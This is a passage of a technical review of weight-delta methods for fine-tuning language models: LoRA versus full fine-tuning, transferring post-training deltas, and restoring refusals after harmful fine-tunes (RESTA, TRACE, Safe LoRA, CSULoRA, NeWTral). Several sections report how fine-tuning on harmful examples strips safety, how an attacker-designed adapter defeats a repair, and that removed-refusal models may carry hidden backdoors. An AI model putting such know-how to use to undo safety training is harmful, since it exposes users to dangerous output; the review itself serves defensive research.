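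Two other adapters that Mou and colleagues trained, one on 4,000 finance examples and one on 4,000 programming examples, are consistent with this. Both overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did, and both did more damage.

### Reasoning models

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Refusal training can make such models markedly worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax. The study used three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. The training data paired harmful requests with a short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal.

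Full fine-tuning ran for 5 passes through the data and rank-1 adapter training ran for 10, with a checkpoint tested after every pass. Both methods made the models refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning reduced accuracy in mathematics, science and programming, while the adapters kept accuracy close to that of the original models. The adapters caused slight losses in a few cases, such as programming with the 14-billion-parameter model, and improved the 7-billion-parameter model on all the reasoning tests.

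The many checkpoints are a strength of the study, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods. That is 50 times the rate Mou and colleagues chose for full fine-tuning, and it probably made full fine-tuning look worse than it would have at a lower rate.

Refusals also caused some of the measured loss in reasoning. An earlier programming test began every answer for the model with a line introducing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this line because it forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused. They did not measure needless refusals separately. They also left out jailbreaks, so the finding that rank 1 is enough applies only to plainly worded harmful requests.

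They also varied the adapter on the 14-billion model:

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best balance between safety and mathematics, and was at or near the best for science. Higher ranks did not help.
- **Type of matrix.** Adapting the MLPs alone worked about as well as adapting attention too. Within the MLPs, the best choice was the up-projection, one of two matrices that read from the residual stream. Adapting only the other one (the gate) or the down-projection, which writes the result back, worked less well.
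- **Layers.** With only the up-projections adapted, layers 17 to 32 of 48 did better than layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. They matched the full set of layers on mathematics and science and came slightly behind on programming.

Thinking Machines Lab's results also favour MLPs. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-128 adapters on the MLPs learned better than rank-256 adapters on attention, although the two had nearly the same number of trained values.

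A rough calculation shows why a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity for refusals. By Thinking Machines Lab's estimates, a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and memorising a training set takes at most about 1 bit per token. If 4,000 refusals average 200 tokens each, they contain at most about 800,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million values, enough to store about 6 million bits.

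An adapter can have enough capacity and still fail to learn. In the Steer2Edit experiments, rank-1 adapters trained on small sets of refusals had almost no effect, perhaps because of the learning rate or the small number of training steps. Mou and colleagues found that rank made only a slight difference, although very high ranks weakened the safety gains and very low ranks reduced utility slightly more.

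Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested the orthogonality explanation. Averaged over layers, adapters overlapped with the original weights only slightly less than full fine-tuning did. This gap was much smaller than the one Mou and colleagues found in their most similar matrices. Penalising overlap during training made no significant difference. Removing the overlap after training improved results on some tests and worsened them on others. It also weakened refusals until the researchers scaled up the remaining delta. Overlap with the leading directions is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the damage.

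### A theory of spare rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a different explanation, based on a simplified model with a single weight matrix. Let M be the matrix that performs the base task perfectly and N the one that performs the new task. The inputs for one task are at right angles to the inputs for the other. Training starts from M and uses examples of the new task.

Those examples also contain a little random noise along the inputs that M uses. The correct answer never depends on this noise, so M's weights only add error, and training gradually shrinks them. Full fine-tuning eventually erases M and leaves exactly N.

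A rank-r adapter can't erase all of M. It uses its rank first for N, where it can reduce the error most, and spends only the rest on erasing M, starting with M's strongest direction. If N has rank n and r is at least n, the loss on the base task is at most about

C·(r − n)/D, where D = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁²

- C is the loss of a model that predicts zero for everything.
- σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of M, largest first.
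- D is the stable rank of M, which counts its directions but gives less weight to the weaker ones.

For example, suppose M has 100 equally strong directions, so D is 100, and the new task has rank 1. A rank-8 adapter has 7 more ranks than the task needs, and these spare ranks can cause at most 7% of the maximum loss. If one direction dominates M, so that D is 1.2, a single spare rank can cause up to 83% of the maximum loss.

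Low rank also limits how well an adapter can learn the new task. If the task has stable rank E, a rank-r adapter leaves at least C·(1 − r/E) of the loss on it. Adapters should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability being protected is complex. Refusal seems to be simple, since a single direction in the activations can control much of it, and reasoning is presumably complex. Full fine-tuning nevertheless produced deltas with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the extra directions damage reasoning.

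In this theory, full fine-tuning forgets M only because training continues long after the model has learned N. With a signal strength of 1, a noise strength of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent removes 20% of the remaining error on the new task but only 0.2% of M. After 20 steps, the model has learned about 99% of N and kept 96% of M. Erasing 99% of M would take about 2,300 steps. Early stopping would therefore protect the base task about as well as a low rank does.

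### Why the two safety studies disagree

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried refusal training on an ordinary instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, but adapters did not balance safety and utility well there. They attribute this to the base ability, since following instructions is probably simpler than reasoning and so has less room for spare rank. But Mou and colleagues got their good results on instruction-tuned models.

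The theory does not explain the failure very well. Rank 1 was the default in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments, and a new task has a rank of at least 1, so a rank-1 adapter should have no spare rank. The theory might still apply layer by layer. If refusal requires no change in some layers, an adapter there has nothing useful to learn and all of its rank is spare. The stable rank of instruction following is also a guess, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure it.

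The experiments differ in several other ways that could matter:

| | Mou and colleagues | Xue and Mirzasoleiman |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 to 14 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
| Adapter learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Safety data | Jailbreaks with safe answers written by GPT-4 | Harmful requests with refusals |
| Utility tests | Conversation, MMLU, mathematics, programming | Three short tests of reading and inference |

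Model size and learning rate seem the most likely causes. A small model has less spare capacity, and a learning rate five times higher changes its weights more at each step. The utility tests may also have contributed. Two of the three, COPA and CB, have public validation sets of only 100 and 56 questions, so a few changed answers can move the score by several points. If mathematics and programming count as complex abilities in an instruction-tuned model too, Mou and colleagues' results may even fit the theory. Running their procedure on the 1.5-billion-weight model would help separate these explanations. For now, evidence from models of 7 billion weights or more does not reliably predict what an adapter will do to a very small one.

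### The case for well-tuned full fine-tuning

The belief that adapters do less damage than full fine-tuning comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). The paper compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, and measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and elementary science. After instruction tuning on code, that average was 0.51 with a rank-64 adapter and 0.41 with full fine-tuning. In mathematics the scores were nearly equal, at 0.57 with a rank-256 adapter and 0.56 with full fine-tuning. Adapters also learned less in several of the experiments, so part of their advantage could have come from changing the model less.

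Shuttleworth and colleagues found that adapters usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. However, adapters could cause more forgetting if α or the learning rate was poorly chosen.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, repeated the comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning with a range of learning rates and several checkpoints per run. They trained GPT-2 on mathematics, programming and instruction following, and Llama-2-7B on mathematics. In the GPT-2 experiments, for every adapter checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. The Llama results followed the same pattern. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced the earlier result that adapters forget less. Lowering the learning rate can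 also make full fine-tuning learn less and forget less.

The advantage depended on using the same training algorithm as in pre-training. Liu and colleagues suggest that each algorithm leaves characteristic patterns in a model's activations, and that further training with the same algorithm disturbs them less. A developer who doesn't know how a model was pre-trained may not get the full benefit.

Joshi and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama models on one task and measured the average change on five others, including resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmful requests.

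| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain on new task | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.00005 | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.00001 | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 0.00005 | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 0.000005 | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 0.0001 | 128 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 0.00002 | 16 | +6.2 | −2.7 |

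The batch size is the number of examples used for each update. On MMLU, the gentler settings produced a larger gain and less forgetting. On IFEval, they produced a gain 4.4 points smaller but avoided nearly all the forgetting.

Tuning did not remove every trade-off. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the US bar exam, the best-balanced run still lost an average of 9.9 points in other areas, and about 19 in mathematics. Runs that forgot a great deal had not changed the weights noticeably more than runs that forgot little, and Mou and colleagues' adapters had changed the weights more while doing less harm. A developer therefore can't judge a delta by its size alone and has to test the model.

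That testing can take fairly little compute. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch size and running a binary search over learning rates, moving to a lower rate whenever the other abilities lose more than 2 points. This method needed 4 runs per task instead of 21 and found the best settings for two of the three tasks. Checking only MMLU, mathematics and refusals led to the same choices as the full set of nine tests.

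These two studies weaken the claim that full fine-tuning has to damage a model, but they don't show that it works better than adapters for safety training. Joshi and colleagues did not test adapters, and neither study trained models to refuse. Refusal data may be harder to learn without side effects than chemistry or mathematics, because it contains only examples of declining and so doesn't show the model when to help.

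Some evidence against adapters also comes from unfair comparisons. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that an adapter learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning in a model with 205 million weights. But it used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, which probably worsened the adapter's results.

The learning rate also affects comparisons among adapters. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), LoRA forgot the least of six parameter-efficient methods in 9 of 12 settings. It forgot the most in one of the other three, where the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate for it.

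### Where full fine-tuning is the better choice

Full fine-tuning is better when the training data contain more information than an adapter can store. Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 and found that each learned as fast as full fine-tuning until it ran out of capacity, then more slowly. An adapter should easily store refusals or a change of tone, but may not have room for a new language or a large body of specialist knowledge. Even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for each answer. Each answer supplies only about one bit of information, so 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits.

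Large batches also favour full fine-tuning. In one set of experiments, adapters fell further behind as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods learned best with small batches, so the gap matters mainly to developers who use large batches to finish training sooner.

The evidence is mixed on which method causes less forgetting when a model learns several tasks in turn. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that adapters tended to forget earlier tasks more than full fine-tuning did, as intruder dimensions accumulated. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the reverse in BERT, a small model, where average forgetting was 0.6% with adapters and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But the fully fine-tuned model finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so the adapters must have learned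 less to begin with.

Full fine-tuning may also suit a developer who needs the lowest attack success rate and can accept some loss of utility. On Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning stopped nearly all of the WildJailbreak attacks, while the adapter let through about one in thirteen. Training the adapter for longer or applying it at a higher strength might close that gap, but Mou and colleagues did not test either.

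A developer who chooses full fine-tuning can limit the damage with replay, which means continuing to train on material the model already handles well. Marek and colleagues let the model write this material itself and penalised any change in its predictions on it:

total loss = loss on new examples + β × change in predictions on replayed text

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. It worked equally well with text from another source. Training the model to predict that outside text, without the penalty, caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn a new kind of text.

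This may explain why mixed data did so little for Mou and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Qwen model. GPT-4 wrote the answers in their ordinary examples, so the model had to learn GPT-4's style along with the refusals. Its conversation score fell from 7.65 to 6.80, while the adapter scored 7.64. A stronger test of full fine-tuning would use the model's own answers and penalise changes to its predictions. The replayed prompts should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model trained on refusals is most likely to start declining those.

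## Reusing a delta on another model and restoring lost safety

Developers sometimes make a delta on one checkpoint and add it to another. They may do this to avoid repeating post-training when a new pre-trained model comes out, or to restore refusals that a later fine-tune has weakened. The delta may not work if the two checkpoints' weights differ too much.

### Moving post-training to a new model

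Turning a pre-trained model into an assistant takes instruction data, preference data and often reinforcement learning. Instead of repeating this work for an updated model, a developer can compute

W' = W_new + λ(W_instruct − W_old)

where W_old is the old pre-trained model, W_instruct is its instruction-tuned version, and W_new is the updated pre-trained model. In 2023 researchers named this difference a chat vector. They used it to make versions of Llama 2 follow instructions after extra pre-training in other languages.

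Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, took the delta from Llama 3 and added it to the pre-trained Llama 3.1 at λ = 1. These are some of their scores for the models with 70 billion weights:

| Test | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1, pre-trained | Llama 3.1 plus Llama 3 delta | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 82.0 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| IFEval | 81.5 | 66.2 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
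| MATH (competition problems) | 50.0 | 16.2 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| API-Bank (using tools) | 85.2 | 13.3 | 82.9 | 90.0 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 76.2 | – | 75.9 | 80.1 |

The combined model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average without any training. The old Llama 3 Instruct also reached about 95%, so the upgrade gained nothing overall at this size. The combined model with 8 billion weights averaged 59.9, compared with 58.9 for the old instruct model and 66.3 for the new one.

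The method is more useful when the new model was trained on information that the old one was not. Cao and colleagues continued pre-training Llama 3.1 on a document that was new to it, then added the post-training delta. The resulting model answered 77% of 60 questions about the document correctly, while the ordinary instruct model answered none correctly. Most general scores changed little, although the 8-billion-weight model lost 9 points on a programming test and 11 on a test of calling software functions.

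They also moved the delta of a medical version of Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The average score on six medical tests fell from 93.0 to 89.8, still well above Llama 3 Instruct's 77.5. Combining half of this delta with half of Llama 3.1's own instruct delta raised the MATH score from 24.4 to 40.8 but lowered the medical average to 84.1.

A simple sum predicts most of the results:

new pre-trained score + old instruct score − old pre-trained score

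For the larger model on MMLU, this gives 78.5 + 82.0 − 78.8 = 81.7, exactly the measured score. Across more than 500 scores at each model size, the sum accounted for over 99% of the variation. The sum can still be far off on a single test. For API-Bank it gives 60.6, but the combined model scored 82.9. Pre-trained models often fail such tests because they don't answer in the required format, so their scores poorly predict what the delta will add.

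None of the 12 tests measured refusals, so a developer who transfers post-training this way should test safety again, even if every capability score carries over.

### Why the models must be related

As with subtraction, the two models must have the same architecture. They also need the same tokenizer, because each row of the input matrix belongs to one token. If row 500 stands for "cat" in one model and "tax" in the other, the delta changes the wrong word.

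A delta made for one model may not work on another, even if their weight matrices have the same shapes. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same function with their neurons in a different order. Suppose the first neuron of an MLP in model A responds to questions and the second to computer code, while model B has them the other way round. A delta that changes the first neuron's output would change how model A handles questions and how model B handles code. Models that descend from the same checkpoint usually keep their neurons in the same order.

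A delta can even be reused on a model with a different architecture if the two models share an ancestor. In *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach Qwen2.5-7B Hungarian, Serbian and Bengali without damaging its other languages. Their method, DeltaMoE, turns each MLP into a mixture of experts, with four copies of the original MLP and a router that picks two of them for each token. They froze one copy of each MLP and the rest of the original weights, and trained the other three copies and the router on 3 billion tokens of each new language.

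They then added the delta from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They added the attention part directly and the MLP part to all four experts, which makes sense because every expert began as a copy of the same MLP.

| Model | New languages | Original languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| All weights trained, then delta added | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Same, with twice the training text | 73.0 | 77.9 |
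| Instruct model trained, then averaged with the original | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| DeltaMoE | 75.0 | 81.2 |

The frozen weights had not changed, so adding the delta to them gives exactly the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The router sent nearly all English tokens to the frozen expert, which probably explains why performance in the original languages fell so little. The drawback is that the model grows from 7.6 billion weights to 24.7 billion, of which 13.3 billion are active for each token.

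### Predicting whether a transfer will work

Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, moved a different kind of delta, produced by distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". They made a student by removing about half the layers of a pre-trained Qwen3-4B, trained it by distillation, and subtracted its starting weights from its trained weights to get the delta. They then added this delta to students made in the same way from the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the model.

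One training run of about 12 hours on four GPUs could therefore serve several versions. On mathematics, the Qwen students performed almost as well as students that the researchers had distilled separately. Results with Olmo and Llama models were less consistent.

To investigate why transfer was more reliable for some models than others, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues compared the borrowed delta with the delta they got by distilling each version separately. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.73 to 0.75 for most Qwen and Olmo models, where transfer was reliable; 0.57 to 0.64 for models made only for reasoning, where it was partly reliable; and 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it was unreliable. The deltas were nearly equal in length, so they differed mainly in direction.

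If two deltas have the same length and a cosine of c, adding the borrowed one leaves the weights √(2 − 2c) delta lengths from the intended result. That distance is 0.71 for c = 0.75 and 1.18 for c = 0.30. Adding nothing would leave a distance of 1, so the Llama delta, at 1.18, took the weights further from the target than no delta would have. On mathematics, it still beat the main alternative that needed no further training, inserting layers from the instruct model into the distilled student, so distance between weights is at best a rough guide to performance.

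The cosine is also of little help before a transfer, because calculating it requires the delta from a separate distillation, the run that the method is meant to avoid. Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues compared only seven models and describe the result as preliminary. They leave open why some transfers work.

### Adding safety back as a vector

The same arithmetic can restore safety that a model lost during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model for a new task can weaken its refusals, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune models on their own data, because a company can't predict what each customer will upload.

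Bhardwaj, Do and Poria proposed a remedy called RESTA in 2024. A developer trains a copy of the aligned model (the one that still refuses harmful requests) to be unsafe, and uses the difference as a safety vector:

W' = W_tuned + λ(W_aligned − W_unsafe)

Here W_tuned is the customer's fine-tuned model. Adding the vector subtracts the harmful delta, so this is task-vector subtraction applied to a different checkpoint.

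The calculation is fast. When Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *TRACE*, preparing the vector took 140 seconds and each repair took 7. But the strength, λ, was hard to choose. At λ = 1, 99% of answers were safe after repairing a model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, but only 15% were safe after repairing one fine-tuned on 500 examples from another dataset.

Raising λ repaired more of the damage but made other customers' models worse. Over the range Li and colleagues tried, the share of safe answers from the model trained on 500 harmful examples rose from 10% to 74%. At the same strengths, a harmless customer's model fell from 50 to 6 in its score for summarising conversations. A company could adjust λ for each model, but it would first have to measure how badly each one was damaged.

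### Retraining on a single example

A short round of further training can restore safety without a safety vector. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that training on a single refusal returns a model's safety to its level before the harmful fine-tune, however many harmful examples the fine-tune used, without reducing utility. In Li and colleagues' version of the method, the example is a question about bypassing security checks and an answer that declines to help. The repair took about 15 seconds per model.

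Their results agree with the original claim only when the damage was light. One example restored safe answers to 100% in Llama after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, but to only 67% after 500 and 13% after 1,000. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 36%, 53% and 2%. The method usually left task accuracy within a point or two of its previous level, but in one case Llama's accuracy at writing database queries fell from 81% to 19%.

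Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but the pattern is still plausible. Training repeatedly on one refusal can move the weights only a limited distance, because the gradient becomes very small once the model has learned the refusal. Whether that is enough to restore safety probably depends on how strongly the harmful fine-tune changed the model.

### A patch trained on simulated damage

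TRACE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, trains a safety delta on models at many stages of damage. It alternates between two steps:

1. Switch off the patch and fine-tune the whole model on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary ones. This imitates a customer's fine-tune.
2. Freeze the damaged model, switch on the patch, and train only the patch, so that the combination refuses harmful requests and still does ordinary tasks.

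The patch is a rank-64 adapter on every weight matrix in the attention and MLP layers. By the end, it has had to work on a long series of increasingly damaged models. The company then adds the same patch to every customer's model at λ = 1.

The next table compares three repairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first four columns of numbers show the share of safe answers to harmful requests. The fourth is for a model trained on a mix of maths problems and 500 harmful examples, and the last column shows that model's accuracy on GSM8K.

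| Repair | 100 harmful examples | 500 harmful examples | 1,000 harmful examples | Mixed data | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 10% | 11% | 12% | 40% |
| Safety vector | 99% | 15% | 8% | 21% | 43% |
| One example | 100% | 67% | 13% | 33% | 40% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Models patched with TRACE gave safe answers at least 94% of the time in every test in this series, which also covered Qwen3.5-9B, and their task accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points. The patch was only slightly less effective when the harmful fine-tune ran for 30 passes instead of 5. Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes, and adding it to a customer's model took 0.4 seconds.

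The varied training was essential. With a patch trained only on the undamaged model, 16% of answers were safe. With one trained only on the most damaged model, 9% were safe, about the same as with no repair. Leaving out the ordinary examples in either step made the model repeat the same tokens and reduced its MMLU score to chance.

The quality of the patch also mattered more than the formula for adding it. When Li and colleagues replaced the usual safety vector with their patch and retuned λ, the share of safe answers rose from 74% to 98% and the summarisation score rose from 6 to 46.

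The size of the original damage is less certain. In the main results, automatic classifiers rated at most 18% of the unrepaired models' answers as safe after harmful fine-tuning. A GPT model using a stricter definition of harmful help classified 23 to 58% of the unrepaired models' answers as refusals, compared with 94 to 100% after the repair. TRACE clearly helped, but by less than the main table suggests.

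All the refusals in the patch's training data use the same sentence. Li and colleagues leave the problem of needlessly refusing borderline requests to future work. In their tests, they also assume that customers can use the repaired model but can't download its weights and undo the repair.

### Limiting an update to a safe subspace

Another group of methods changes the customer's delta instead of adding a second one. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from the difference between an aligned model and its pre-trained version:

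V = W_aligned − W_pretrained

The method assumes that alignment training used the main directions of V to make the model safe, so it treats them as a safe subspace. In layers where the customer's delta lies mostly outside this subspace, the method keeps only the part of the delta that lies inside it.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a gradual one. Their method finds the main input and output directions of V and divides the customer's delta into four blocks, according to whether each block lies inside or outside the subspace on each side. The block inside on both sides stays unchanged. The method multiplies each of the others by

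E_ref / (E_ref + E_b)

where E_b is the sum of the block's squared entries. E_ref is the same sum for the unchanged block, plus 5% of the total for the whole delta. A block that is large compared with the unchanged one therefore shrinks most.

For example, suppose only the first entry of the input and the first entry of the output lie in the safe subspace, and the delta is

ΔW = [[2, 1], [0, 4]]

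The squared entries are 4, 1, 0 and 16, so E_ref is 4 + 0.05 × 21 = 5.05. The entry 1 shrinks to 0.83 and the entry 4 shrinks to 0.96, giving [[2, 0.83], [0, 0.96]]. Keeping only the part inside the output subspace would have given [[2, 1], [0, 0]]. The last step finds the nearest matrix with the adapter's original rank. The method requires no training, but it needs both the aligned model and its pre-trained version.

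To test this, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe answers. They included the unsafe answers because harmless data did not consistently weaken safety in their early trials. They measured utility as the average score on IFEval.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Utility | Gemma-3-4B: attack success | Utility |
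|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safety vector (RESTA) | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA removed nearly all successful attacks and kept most or all of the utility gain. Safe LoRA did almost as well on Gemma but failed on Llama, perhaps because it uses a fixed threshold to decide which layers to change. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no familiar refusal phrase, so the test did not measure how harmful the answer was.

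The delta −V would undo alignment completely, but Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged and CSULoRA would leave it almost unchanged. Both methods rely on projection onto the subspace that V defines, and −V lies in that subspace just as V does. They can therefore work only if harmful fine-tunes mostly change the weights in other directions.

### Translating an unsafe adapter into a safe one

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) doubt that any fixed subspace can work for all adapters. They trained pairs of adapters in eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. One adapter in each pair learned only the subject, and the other also learned from safety data. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change that would make the first adapter safe.

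These corrections were nearly orthogonal across fields, with an average cosine of 0.028 between pairs. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since two training runs on the same data can also produce different adapters. Comparing several corrections for the same field would show how much.

Their method, NeWTral, uses neural networks to predict the safe adapter's weights from the unsafe ones. One network makes small corrections that preserve the subject knowledge, and another makes large corrections that can erase it. For each matrix W in the adapter, a router chooses a number g between 0 and 1 and combines their outputs:

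W_repaired = (1 − g)·W_small + g·W_large

The networks need training on pairs of adapters for each base model. After that, they can repair a new adapter in a single pass, without training data.

Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the repair reduced average attack success from about 70% to 13%. Answers to ordinary questions in the adapter's field remained about 88% similar to the originals, and accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 points. All seven were pre-trained models with no refusal training, so the repair added refusals they had never had. On 14 adapters from a public website, the share of harmful and coherent answers fell only from 49% to 35%. An attacker with access to the networks could also design an adapter to defeat the repair. In one test, such an adapter answered 85% of harmful questions after the repair, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without the attack.

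Arazzi and colleagues also tested CSULoRA, and it reduced attack success only from 54% to 44%, a much worse result than its developers, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, had found. The adapters in this test had learned professional subjects without any deliberately unsafe answers, so the damage may have been different. The developers had also changed only the attention matrices, which may be easier to repair than a whole model.

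### Does safety have its own subspace?

The subspace methods assume that the directions responsible for safety differ from those that carry useful abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They built candidate subspaces from the delta of general alignment training and, separately, from the delta of training on safe answers alone. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, harmful answers, or a mixture of the two.

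Deltas from training on harmful answers and deltas from training on mathematics had about the same share of their squared length inside the candidate subspaces, whereas the shares should differ if those subspaces were specific to safety. Neither share was larger than in a random subspace of the same size. But the part of a delta inside a candidate subspace had stronger effects than an equally large part in a random subspace. It improved mathematics more when the delta came from training on mathematics, and made answers more harmful when the delta came from training on harmful ones. The leading directions of alignment training therefore seem to be ones along which any change has a large effect.

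Ponkshe and colleagues next tried to make the delta learned from the mixed data, in which 20% of the examples were harmful, less harmful by removing the part inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing this part lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

They also compared the main directions of the deltas with one another. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors for the main output directions of two deltas, the overlap is

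‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The value is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. The largest overlap was between the mathematical and harmful deltas, not between the harmful and alignment deltas. In models trained only on safe answers, the safety delta overlapped most with the mathematical one. Activations showed no separate region for harmful prompts either. Two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics problems.

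This does not contradict Mou and colleagues' finding that safety adapters barely overlap with the leading directions of the original weights. They compared a delta with the weights it changes, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compared deltas with one another. It also does not rule out a delta that changes safety on its own. The overlap measure ignores signs, so a delta that adds refusals and its exact opposite have an overlap of 1. Two deltas can also share output directions but respond to different inputs.

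The result mainly calls into question Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, which take their subspaces from the alignment delta. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace may contain much besides safety. The result is a weaker objection to safety vectors, which add a delta in a chosen direction instead of filtering by subspace. Overlap with useful abilities could still explain why safety vectors did so much damage at high strengths. TRACE, NeWTral and retraining on one example don't require a separate safety subspace. TRACE trains its patch on examples of both what to restore and what to leave alone.

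CSULoRA reduced attack success much more than it reduced utility, but the reason is still unclear. Shrinking almost any part of the adapter might have done the same, because unsafe behaviour may need a stronger delta than following instructions does. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did not compare their method with a random subspace or with the same adapter at a lower λ. Either comparison would take little compute and would show whether the choice of subspace matters.

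## Checking an edited model: side effects, unintended spread and durability

Choosing λ already involves some testing, but those tests cover the target behaviour and a few abilities that the developer expects to be at risk. They can miss damage elsewhere, and they describe the model only as it is before anyone trains it further. A fuller check gives the original and edited models the same prompts and works through six tests:

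| Test | Failure it can show |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour in new formats | The delta works only on prompts like those used to make it |
| General ability | The model has lost knowledge, reasoning or programming skill |
| Coherence of written answers | The model repeats itself, drifts off the subject or writes nonsense |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | The model has lost safety training, or refuses too much |
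| Unrelated traits | The change has spread to honesty, values or manner |
| Behaviour after further training | The old behaviour returns when someone fine-tunes the model |

The tests that take the least effort come first, and a failure early in the list can make later results meaningless. For example, a model that writes nonsense would pass a test of its values because it never gives dangerous advice.

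### Running the tests

A new format can be a different wording, a long conversation, another language or another chat template. Perin and colleagues' training-free deltas had much weaker effects on tests unlike the original prompts. Factual edits made in English often had little effect in Hindi.

Tests of general ability should include tasks with written answers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, used activation steering on 16 open models and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's writing. Evaluators should also score coherence separately for the same reason. A second language model can rate the answers, and counting the answers that reach the token limit will catch loops.

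Weight edits can strengthen a model's safety training, but they can also remove it, by accident or on purpose. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals. They point out that whoever made such an edit could also have added a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A model can pass ordinary tests and still have a backdoor, because those tests rarely contain the trigger.

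A control helps show what caused a change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of bad behaviour alongside ability, coherence and refusals. It pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effects of fine-tuning in general. For a calculated delta, a random delta of the same size can serve as a similar control.

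### Emergent misalignment

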